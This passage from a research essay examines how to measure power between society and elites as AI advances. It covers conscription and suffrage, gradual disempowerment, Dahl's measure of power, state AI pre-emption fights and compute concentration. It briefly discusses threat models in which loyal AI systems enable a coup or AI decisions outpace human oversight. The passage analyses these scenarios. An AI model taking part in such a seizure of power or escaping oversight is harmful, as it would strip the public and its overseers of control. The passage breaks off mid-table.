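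The timing helps to separate the two explanations. Governments trading concessions for cooperation should have made them during a war, when they needed soldiers most, whereas the danger of revolt should have peaked just after it, when the soldiers came home with no enemy left to fight. Conscription also had no visible effect on votes for women, whom states rarely conscripted, or on other democratic reforms. This evidence favours the bargain explanation. Conscription in peacetime was not enough to win concessions, which suggests that they depend on how much a government needs people at the time.

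Fear of revolt played a part elsewhere, though. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) studied Europe from 1820 to 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat that rulers perceived. It found robust evidence that this threat led governments to extend the vote, and some evidence that war did too. Both studies are consistent with the idea that society gains strength from being needed, as conscripts were, and from being organised, as revolutionaries were.

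If AI systems did most of the fighting, governments would have less reason to make this kind of bargain. But most adults in the world already have the vote, at least on paper, and the evidence covers how people gained it, not whether governments take it away when they stop needing soldiers. Great powers have needed fewer soldiers since about 1970, and established democracies have not responded by restricting the vote to fewer classes. Ingesson and colleagues also found no sign that conscript armies protect democracies from coups, so bringing back the draft would be a doubtful defence against an AI-enabled coup.

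### The case that AI erodes dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of this argument. It argues that people keep economies and states serving them in two ways. They do so explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so implicitly, because institutions need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, which limits how badly institutions can fail them. This need has always existed, so it is easy to overlook how much it protects people.

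AI could remove the implicit route one decision at a time. A company that insists on human staff may lose business to one that doesn't. A government may automate its army because a rival is doing so, or automate its offices because software is cheaper than staff and won't build up an independent power base. As people lose economic influence, they also find it harder to defend the explicit route, while AI companies can use their growing profits to influence policy and public opinion.

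In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even the elite loses control, because AI systems make most decisions too quickly and in too much detail for anybody to oversee. They also warn that people might keep getting richer through investments or government payments while having less and less influence on what the economy produces. Rising living standards would therefore not show that people had kept their influence.

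In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) explicitly compare AI with oil and apply the comparison to companies as well as states. They expect AI to create a stronger incentive to neglect people than the resource curse does, partly because AI won't run out. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that fed into the series, stresses that AI could also make those who already hold power harder to displace, in addition to affecting inequality between people.

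A coup could produce the same result much faster. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a head of state who seized power with loyal AI systems could then replace even the human allies who had helped him. Forethought says this would require AI much more capable than today's, and that the army or the government would first have to be using systems with such loyalties.

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI’s economic peril to democracy*, describe a less direct route. If human work loses value, inequality grows and the rich gain more influence over politics. This weakens democracy, which then does less to reduce inequality, so inequality grows further. On this account, a falling labour share is dangerous even if strikes still work, because it changes who can afford to buy influence.

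### Replies

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption. In these scenarios, people lose their jobs and influence over many years, during which they would still have enough of both to object. Mass unemployment might lead to strikes, new laws or a financial crisis that halted the building of data centres. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that competition would put any one country or company that stopped at a severe disadvantage. They may be right, but they have to show that the pressure to continue would outweigh opposition at every stage, including the early ones, when governments still need most people.

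Bottlenecks give people another source of leverage. As the production example shows, workers with a small share of income may still be able to stop all production. But if the last bottleneck is a few thousand chip engineers or power-plant operators, most of the public gains no leverage, because the elite depends only on a small group that it can pay very well. Governments could also create bottlenecks on purpose. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to stage a coup.

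Pensioners are a harder case for the theory because they show that a group can be politically strong even when the elite doesn't need its labour. In rich democracies, retired people do little paid work and hardly ever serve in the army, yet governments spend a great deal on them. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger people have reason to support this spending because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves.

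This is good evidence that economic usefulness is not the only thing protecting people. It is weaker evidence about a world without human soldiers and officials, because pensioners' votes count only as long as the people who run elections and enforce the law do their jobs. Automating most offices and factories might therefore leave democracy in place if people still staffed the army, the courts and the police. Those institutions seem the most important to watch, even though they employ a small part of the workforce.

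### What the 2026 figures show

The US labour share is at its lowest since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026. According to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs site Indeed, it was 65% in the early 1950s. Kulveit and colleagues describe the US labour share as stable at around 60% for over a century, but their measure covers the whole economy.

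FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share fell by 1.6% over the past year, or about 0.9 percentage points. That is several times the average annual decline since the 1950s. But one year is too short to establish a new trend, and the share was falling long before AI could have had much effect. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes.

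Quarterly figures published before and after a data revision are not directly comparable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave a labour share of 53.0% for the third quarter and called it the lowest on record. Its figure for the second quarter had been 52.8%, but it published that before its annual revision of the data in autumn 2026. For the third quarter to be a record low, the revised second-quarter figure must be higher than 53.0%, which means the share fell between the two quarters.

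Employers have not cut back on human work overall. Hours worked in the third quarter were 0.2% higher than a year earlier, while output was 2.3% higher. The labour share fell because output per hour rose by 2.1% while hourly pay rose by only 1.0% after inflation. A falling labour share with steady hours fits a loss of bargaining power better than it fits replacement by machines, although the threat of replacement could itself hold down wages.

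In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen similarly found that there was no widespread displacement of workers, but that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the cause, the loss of leverage may begin with people whom firms never hire. These people can't strike or be dismissed, so counts of strikes and dismissals won't include them.

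Tax data show even less sign of change, partly because comparable figures for different countries come out a year or more late. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when rich countries' revenue starts to resemble that of resource states. The average OECD country is still far from that point. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of its revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Even a large rise in corporate tax's share of revenue could mean either that the government no longer needed its citizens' income or that voters had made AI companies pay more.

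## Measuring power by who prevails in disputes

Another way to measure power is to look at who got their way in disputes, since a side with plenty of money, members or computer chips can still lose. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues say that a common mistake in measuring power is to reduce it to resources such as money.

Robert Dahl developed this approach in the 1950s. In 1957 he turned his definition of A's power over B into something measurable, the difference between two probabilities:

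power = P(B does x, if A tries to bring it about) − P(B does x, if A does not try)

If a legislature passes 70% of the bills that a company lobbies for and 40% of similar bills that the company ignores, the company's power over such bills is 0.3. Similar bills are hard to find, because a company may choose to lobby for those that would have passed anyway. Dahl also warned about a senator who guesses how a vote will go and then joins the winning side. This "chameleon" looks very powerful because the Senate always votes the way he does.

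In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. He worked out who proposed each option, who opposed it and who won. Different people prevailed in each area, and hardly anyone except the mayor had much influence in more than one. Dahl argued that anyone who believes in a ruling elite should have to name its members and show that they regularly win when others disagree with them.

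### What a record of decisions leaves out

In 1962, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that power also keeps issues from coming up for decision. Matthew Crenson later found an example by comparing two steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary depended on one company, U.S. Steel, which took little part in the debate. People expected it to object, and that was enough to delay the issue. Someone using Dahl's method in Gary in 1955 would have found no dispute for the company to win.

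Steven Lukes went further in 1974, arguing that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they never have a grievance to raise. This is hard to test because it requires knowing what people would otherwise have wanted. Lukes suggested watching what people do when the power over them weakens. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues test this more directly by comparing people who talked to a persuasive AI with people who didn't.

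These objections matter more when an elite loses disputes than when it wins them. An elite that wins most open disputes is probably powerful, but one that loses most of them may still be getting its way on matters that nobody dares to raise.

### Whose wishes become American policy?

The best-known attempt to apply this approach to a whole country is *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published in 2014. Gilens had collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. He estimated support at different income levels and checked whether the change happened within four years. He also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups.

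Gilens and Page used people with median incomes to represent average citizens and people at the 90th income percentile to represent economic elites. They estimated how well each group's support predicted policy, first separately and then holding the other groups' support constant. A score of 0.5 means that moving from the lowest support to the highest raises the chance of a policy change by 50 percentage points.

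| Whose support | Considered separately | Others held constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' support predicts policy fairly well on its own, but hardly at all once the model includes the other groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

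The main difficulty is that average and affluent citizens usually want the same things. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 1,594 of 1,779 policies, or 89.6%. In the other 185 cases, affluent citizens won 98 times and average citizens won 87 times.

Both sides won mostly when a policy change they opposed was not adopted. Changes that only the affluent favoured happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only middle-income people favoured. Branham and colleagues report the gap as statistically significant (p = 0.05), but a standard two-sided test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.09. The affluent may have an advantage, but these cases don't show that they dominate.

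Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the high correlation between the groups' wishes made the original estimates unreliable. When he simulated data in which average citizens had considerable influence, over a fifth of the datasets still showed them having almost none. Gilens replied that correlation makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, and that Bashir had kept only about 5% of the datasets he generated, and those were unusual. With that filter removed and another error corrected, fewer than 1% showed almost no influence. Gilens's argument seems stronger.

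The political scientist Peter Enns raised a different objection, that if policy usually matches what the middle wants, it may not matter much who caused it. His *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* showed that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens (2015) answered in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that getting what you want is different from having influence, since average citizens may win only because the affluent happen to agree with them. This distinction matters for the balance of power because people who win by coincidence will start losing as soon as the elite changes its mind.

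### A statistical trap

Enns (2026) returned to the data with a more serious criticism. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* shows that a restriction in Gilens's earlier work can hide a group's influence. That work looked only at policies on which support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points, which seems sensible because only disagreements can show who wins. The restriction can hide influence through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that exists within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

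As an example, the table below gives invented figures for the share of policies that become law. Each filled cell in the two middle columns represents the same number of policies.

| Support among the poor | Affluent more in favour | Poor more in favour | All policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 35% | none | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | none | 35% | 35% |

Within each kind of policy, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of passing by 10 points. But in the combined data, their support seems to make no difference, because the policies the affluent prefer start with a better chance of passing and tend to have less support among the poor.

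The statistician Andrew Gelman suggested to Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires”* (2026) that this better chance might itself be a sign of affluent power. Enns doubts it, because the same advantage applies to policies that most affluent people oppose. For example, only 17% of affluent people supported a Medicare cut proposed in 1986, but the cut counts as one they preferred because even fewer poor people supported it.

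His correction doesn't prove that politicians listen to the poor, because the corrected method still found that the poor had influence when he simulated politicians who listened only to the affluent. The two groups' preferences are too similar for these data to separate their influence. Enns therefore compared the whole public with interest groups and found that policy followed the public and business groups to a similar extent.

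Studies using Gilens's method have found a bias towards the affluent in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, but they may share its flaws. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) compared about 3,000 policies across countries and found a smaller gap than the original study suggests. PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now* reports that union membership, voter turnout, economic inequality and campaign finance rules did not explain the differences between countries. A country with strong unions therefore may not have a government that responds more equally to rich and poor.

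None of this research measures the elites that matter most for AI. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022. Enns points out that two teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn that much together. Heads of AI companies don't show up in such data, so their influence has to be studied one dispute at a time.

### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 and 2026, the White House and its allies in Congress repeatedly tried to pre-empt state AI laws, either by overriding them with federal rules or by stopping states from making them. Large technology companies lobbied for a single national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

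| Date | Attempt | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Ban on state AI rules in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Provision in the annual defence bill | House Republican leaders gave up |
| December 2025 | Executive order threatening lawsuits and loss of broadband funds | Partly carried out |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a federal law | No law by early December |
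| June 2026 | Draft bill freezing state laws on AI development for three years | A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal in late November |

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the first two defeats to a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, left-wingers such as Bernie Sanders, and Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, also played an important part in the first. Republican and Democratic governors then objected to the executive order, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Society had allies in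 the political elite with their own reason to resist, since pre-emption would have reduced the states' power.

These apparent wins for society came from blocking bills in Congress, which is much easier than passing them. The difficulty of passing bills also protected companies that wanted no binding federal rules, and Congress still hadn't passed comprehensive AI rules by December 2026.

The pressure on states may also have worked without a federal law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes EPIC's view that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". But the lawsuits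 may not have been decisive, because Colorado's governor had asked for changes when he signed the original law.

In Utah, State Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House told Utah legislators that it opposed the bill, and he withdrew it. He plans to reintroduce it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). As Bachrach and Baratz argued, a list of laws passed and votes lost would leave out disputes like this one.

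Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, which changed who would decide the next round. Sixteen days later, Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. The timing suggests that the election gave supporters of state laws more leverage, but the new Congress has not voted yet.

### Laws that companies support

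In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut those models down and would have exposed the developers to lawsuits for serious harm. Much of the industry had opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

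Anthropic published a safety plan before SB 53, so the law required little new from it and put the same duty on its competitors. A simple count of laws would still record SB 53 as a win for the public. Companies can also behave like Dahl's chameleon and endorse a law once they expect it to pass.

It is better to compare what each side first asked for with what it got than to score the whole episode as one win, which would miss the part that mattered more to each side. Advocates won disclosure rules, which other companies had resisted, and the industry avoided the shutdown requirement and the broader liability.

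### Disputes between governments and companies

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War began over a contract: the department wanted to use Anthropic's AI for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

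Anthropic kept its restrictions and was punished for it. The department failed to change the company's mind, but it could turn to another supplier, which limited the harm from the refusal. OpenAI said that its agreement ruled out similar uses, though critics doubted how firmly. If OpenAI was right, the government accepted from OpenAI much of what it had punished Anthropic for demanding. Who prevailed therefore depends on whether one judges by the contract, the punishment or the limits on how the government uses AI, and on when one judges.

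A clearer case came that November. Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive five days earlier. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, and by 23 November they had reinstated him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The board's earlier statement is some evidence of what it would have done without the pressure. But Nvidia had also lost about $1 trillion in market value after Huang left, so investors may have pushed the directors to reinstate him too.

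### Data centres and public opinion

Local disputes over data centres are useful cases for this measure because ordinary residents often oppose a specific project in public. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, with a cooling system designed to use much less water. Residents won the vote and a change in the design, but they did not stop the project.

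Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers, counted $64 billion of American projects that faced such opposition and were blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Developers abandoned or lost only about $18 billion of that. The rest was delayed, which may have had other causes, such as a long wait for a power connection.

Opinion polls help show what the public wants before a decision. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. After the midterms, Lau and colleagues reported an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

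The exit poll shows that voters cared, but not what they wanted done. The Gallup question comes closer to measuring a policy preference, although it doesn't measure which rules or how much delay people would accept. Someone who wants safety rules may still object to a particular law if it raises prices or closes a service they use. Gilens's questions avoided some of this ambiguity by describing specific policy changes.

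Public concern can also put issues on the agenda. AP reports that the White House's March framework included limits on electricity costs and protection for children from AI chatbots, apparently to win over politicians wary of AI. Companies may have to offer concessions on the issues that voters notice to get what they want on the rest.

### When a concession shows power

A company that pauses development of a new model after public criticism may be yielding to its critics, or it may have found a fault that would have driven customers away, or be waiting for more chips. Employees' letters such as "Pacing the Frontier" raise the same problem. A letter is good evidence of what its signatories want, but if their employer later slows down, a researcher still has to find out whether managers had already planned to.

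Voluntary agreements, such as the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, are even harder to score. Companies can agree to what they already planned to do, and they can stop complying when it becomes inconvenient. The best evidence of society's power would be a company doing something costly that it had previously refused to do, and continuing after public attention has moved on.

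A formal win may also change very little. Nvidia lobbied for months for permission to sell its H200 chips to China, and the administration agreed in December 2025. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped. A dataset that recorded only the government's decision would count this as a success for Nvidia.

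### A dataset of AI policy disputes

No existing dataset records AI disputes in a way that would deal with these problems. A useful one would need to include:

- **Positions before the outcome.** What each party asked for, on what date, and what it said in private lobbying if records exist. This helps to identify chameleons.
- **The default.** What would happen if nobody acted, so that researchers can separate blocking a change from achieving one.
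- **Stakes.** What each side stood to gain or lose. Otherwise a rule on labelling AI images would count as much as one on who controls military AI.
- **Allies.** Which elite each side was opposing, and which other elites helped it.
- **Results over time.** What the final text said, whether anyone enforced it, and whether the loser got its way later by another route, as in Tucson.
- **Causes.** The evidence that votes, strikes, lawsuits, money or public pressure moved the result, along with other explanations.

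Gilens's four-year window would be too long for many disputes over AI. Keith quotes Fiefia's objection to a three-year freeze on state laws: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Researchers could score each dispute after three months, one year and four years to see whether society's early wins last.

To find disputes that never became public, researchers could start from demands instead of decisions. They could collect proposals from unions, consumer groups, opinion polls and foreign laws, then check which ones a legislature or company considered. They could also include withdrawn bills. This method would still miss wishes that an elite had prevented people from forming, but it would reveal more disputes than a list of votes would.

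The dataset would also have to be large. If society won 60% of comparable disputes, researchers would need about 200 of them for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. Gilens's 22 years of national polling produced only 185 cases in which middle-income and affluent Americans took opposite sides. Most of the cases would have to come from states, cities and individual companies, because a handful of famous disputes in Washington won't be enough.

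## Measuring AI-derived power and comparing the two sides

Past disputes can't show what an elite could do with a new AI system in the next dispute. Advance warning requires measuring the power that AI gives its holders and comparing it with society's strength.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

In 2025, Kim and colleagues proposed an AI Power Disparity Index that would track four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They think giving a group a single score for its total power is futile, because power is a relationship, and the same company may have a lot of power over universities but little over the state. They would instead describe each group's power over each of the others, using dimensions that Dahl proposed in 1957. The table shows how this might work for civil society's power over AI companies. Kim and colleagues suggest few numerical indicators,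 so those in the last column are illustrations.

| Dimension | Meaning | Example | Possible indicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bases | Resources the group can use | Public attention, data, policy expertise | Budgets and staff of campaign groups |
| Means | Ways of using them | Audits, lawsuits, advocacy | Lawsuits filed per year |
| Scope | What the other side might do in response | Adopt a safety standard | List of demands companies have met |
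| Degree | How much more likely the response becomes | Adoption rises from 20% to 50% | Difference between companies under pressure and similar ones left alone |

They also include how much one side loses by applying pressure and how much the other loses by complying. Their diagram replaces the second of these with how much the other side loses by refusing. An index would need to measure the losses from both complying and refusing, since a demand is most likely to work when the other side would lose a lot by refusing and little by complying.

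Filling in the index would be a lot of work. Four groups have twelve relationships, counting each direction separately, and each relationship has six dimensions, which makes 72 entries. If the index listed ten technology companies separately, it would need 936 entries.

The proposed groups also don't match the division between elite and society. The technology sector includes senior executives and the data scientists who might refuse to work for them, and "government" includes national and local officials. The index covers only the power that actors exercise, which Kim and colleagues call episodic power, and leaves out capacities they may never use. An automated army that had not yet received an unlawful order might therefore have little effect on the scores.

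Kim and colleagues propose choosing the indicators through a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. The experts would first discuss openly what the index should capture, then suggest actor groups, indicators and data sources. They would read a summary of everyone's ideas and the support for each, then revise their answers, repeating this until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because a campaigner may hesitate to contradict a famous professor or executive. The organisers would find some participants by asking early recruits for names, then add people from groups this had missed.

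Nobody appears to have published any scores for the index since. Researchers have run similar surveys about AI, so the method is practical. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed European policymakers, researchers and NGOs about AI governance in two rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which power centralisation was among the five AI risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years. Participants in these two surveys did not rate who has power over whom.

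*Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) scores 135 countries, and one of its three pillars covers how civil society organisations shape, scrutinise and contest AI governance. The pillar's scores are useful evidence of activity, but a country could have many organisations commenting on AI policy and none that could change it.

### Who owns computing power and who uses it

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest part of AI-derived power to count. The research institute Epoch AI converts different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by comparing their peak speeds. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25% and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over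 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

The two-thirds share that Stead and Hobbs give Amazon, Microsoft and Google looks too high. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports Epoch's figures for each company, and these three add up to about 11 million of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, or 55%. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) puts their share of spending on all cloud infrastructure at 67% in the second quarter of 2026, so the two-thirds figure may describe that market instead.

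The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them to build leading models. The table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column compares these estimates with the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks were running at the time, assuming chips take about three months to install.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
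| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the total. If chips take six months to install, fewer were running and the share is about 51%. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the rest runs other companies' models and systems such as those that choose which advertisements and social media posts to show.

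OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A measure based on ownership would make them look almost powerless, while one based on use would leave out Oracle, which mostly rents its chips to others. The company using the chips decides what the models do from day to day, but the owner may be able to cut off access. A government can also try to seize or switch off chips on its territory, whoever owns them. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that more than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. When the elite is the head of the US government, the US share may matter more than Google's.

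These figures also go out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would make up less than a third of the world's compute by the end of 2026. The order may have changed too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's.

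### Access to the best models

A company's leaders may have better AI than the public because they can use a model before its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had about seven months with a system that hardly anyone else could use. No public dataset tracks this gap across companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't require them to publish how much better their internal models are than their public ones.

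Besides getting models earlier, staff may be able to use a version without the safeguards that make the public version refuse some requests, and they can run many more copies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers. At the December level, that leaves about 870,000 H100-equivalents for around a billion users, or one for every 1,150 people. If 5,000 employees shared the other half, each would have about 174. Much of that half goes into building models that the public later uses, so the comparison overstates the staff's advantage. But even if the public had the same model as a company's leaders, it would still be at a disadvantage because it would have much less compute per person.

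Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could narrow the gap, because the developer can't withdraw a copy that someone else has downloaded. Researchers measure their lag as the time between a closed model reaching a certain level and the first open model matching it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, but that figure is old for such a fast-moving field. In May 2026, it described open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality. Lags on public tests may also be misleading if developers prepare their models for those tests.

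The gap in ability between two models can grow even if the lag in time stays constant. If the best models start improving twice as fast, a model three months behind will be twice as far behind in ability. A tenants' group drafting a complaint can probably do without the latest model, but people defending a power grid against a cyber-attack may need it immediately. They also need chips to run it, so even with open weights they would still depend on whoever rents out compute.

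### Suppliers and market concentration

A few suppliers dominate each stage of AI production. Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors and that Nvidia has 83% of the AI chip market. Google depends less on Nvidia than its rivals do, because chips it designed itself provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mostly on Amazon and Google. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, another competitor.

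These suppliers could restrain an AI company, but only if their leaders wanted to. Those leaders are rival elites, so the public can use the suppliers' leverage only indirectly, for example through a government that regulates the supplier or workers willing to stop deliveries.

Economists often summarise a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares:

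HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single company has an HHI of 100², or 10,000. In an example from the US Department of Justice, the HHI of a market with four companies holding shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Squaring the shares gives large companies more weight. US regulators now call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, and they use the index to decide which mergers to scrutinize.

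For ownership of AI compute, the figures that Network World reports give shares of about 25% for Google, 17.5% for Microsoft, 12.5% for Amazon, 11.25% for Meta and 5% for Oracle. Their squares add up to about 1,240. The remaining owners would add at most about 140 if none is larger than Oracle, so ownership is not highly concentrated by this standard. Other parts of the industry look very different:

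| What the shares measure | HHI |
| --- | --- |
| Ownership of AI compute | 1,240 to 1,380 |
| Use by the five developers, as shares of all running compute | At least 325 |
| Use by the same five, as if nobody else had any | 2,220 |
| Sales of AI chips | At least 6,890 |
| Manufacturing of the most advanced chips | At least 8,100 |

The second and third rows use the same five estimates, but the result depends on whether chips that select advertisements belong in the same market as chips that train leading models.

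Even when the market is defined correctly, the HHI measures only how evenly companies share it, not what they can do to anyone else. If every company's AI became ten times more capable, the HHI would not change. A monopoly on pianos would score 10,000 without threatening democracy. A ruler could automate his army with systems from ten suppliers with equal market shares, and the HHI would be only 1,000 even though he no longer depended on soldiers.

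The HHI also doesn't account for alliances. If two companies with 25% each merge, their combined contribution to the index rises from 1,250 to 2,500. If they stay separate but agree to support the same usurper, it remains at 1,250. The HHI is still useful for judging whether customers have alternatives and whether one company could cut off a government, but it shouldn't be used to measure the elite's side of the balance.

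### Putting both sides on one scale

Union members, soldiers and chips have no common unit, so Kim and colleagues would combine them by following the ten steps in a 2008 handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The steps run from defining the concept and choosing data to testing and presenting the result. The most important steps for comparing the two sides are normalisation, weighting and aggregation, and sensitivity analysis.

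**Normalisation** converts indicators to a shared range. A common method, called min-max, gives the lowest observed value 0 and the highest 10:

score = 10 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

According to Epoch, OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1,743,000 at the end of 2025. If 2023 scores 0 and 2025 scores 10, 2024 scores 1.7 on a linear scale and 4.7 on a logarithmic one. The linear scale makes sense if ten times as many chips give ten times as much power, and the logarithmic scale if each doubling of chips adds about the same amount of power. If the index instead scored each company relative to that year's leader, a company that stayed in front would score 10 every year, however much its compute grew.

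Equal scores after normalisation don't mean equal strength. A society might score 5 because it is halfway between the worst-organised and best-organised countries, while an elite scores 5 because it has half as many chips as the leader. Chess ratings avoid this problem because they are based on games between the players. Scores for society and elites would need a similar basis, such as defining equal scores to mean that each side would win half of the serious conflicts between them. Data on who prevailed in past disputes could help set the scale, but there are few disputes to learn from, and AI changes both sides from one dispute to the next.

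**Weighting** determines how much each indicator counts. Experts can divide 100 points between the indicators, or a statistical method can derive weights from how the indicators vary together. Indicators that vary together are not necessarily the ones that decide conflicts, so statistical weights may be less objective than they seem. Using equal weights is also a judgement, because it assumes that every indicator matters equally.

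Overlap between indicators also changes their effective weights. *The Digital Gorilla* treats control over what people accept as fact as an "upstream" power that amplifies other kinds. An index that counted both this control and the money and votes it brought in would count some of the same power twice. The handbook's multivariate analysis is meant to identify such overlaps before weights are assigned.

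### Two societies and one elite

Suppose we had a common scale for measuring power. Society A scores 8 on its capacity to organise but only 2 on the elite's dependence on it, perhaps because machines do most of the work. Society B scores 5 on both. Each faces an elite with a strength of 4.5. The table combines these invented scores in three ways.

| | Calculation for A | Society A | Society B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
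| Arithmetic mean | (8 + 2) / 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | √(8 × 2) | 4 | 5 |
| Minimum | The lower of 8 and 2 | 2 | 5 |

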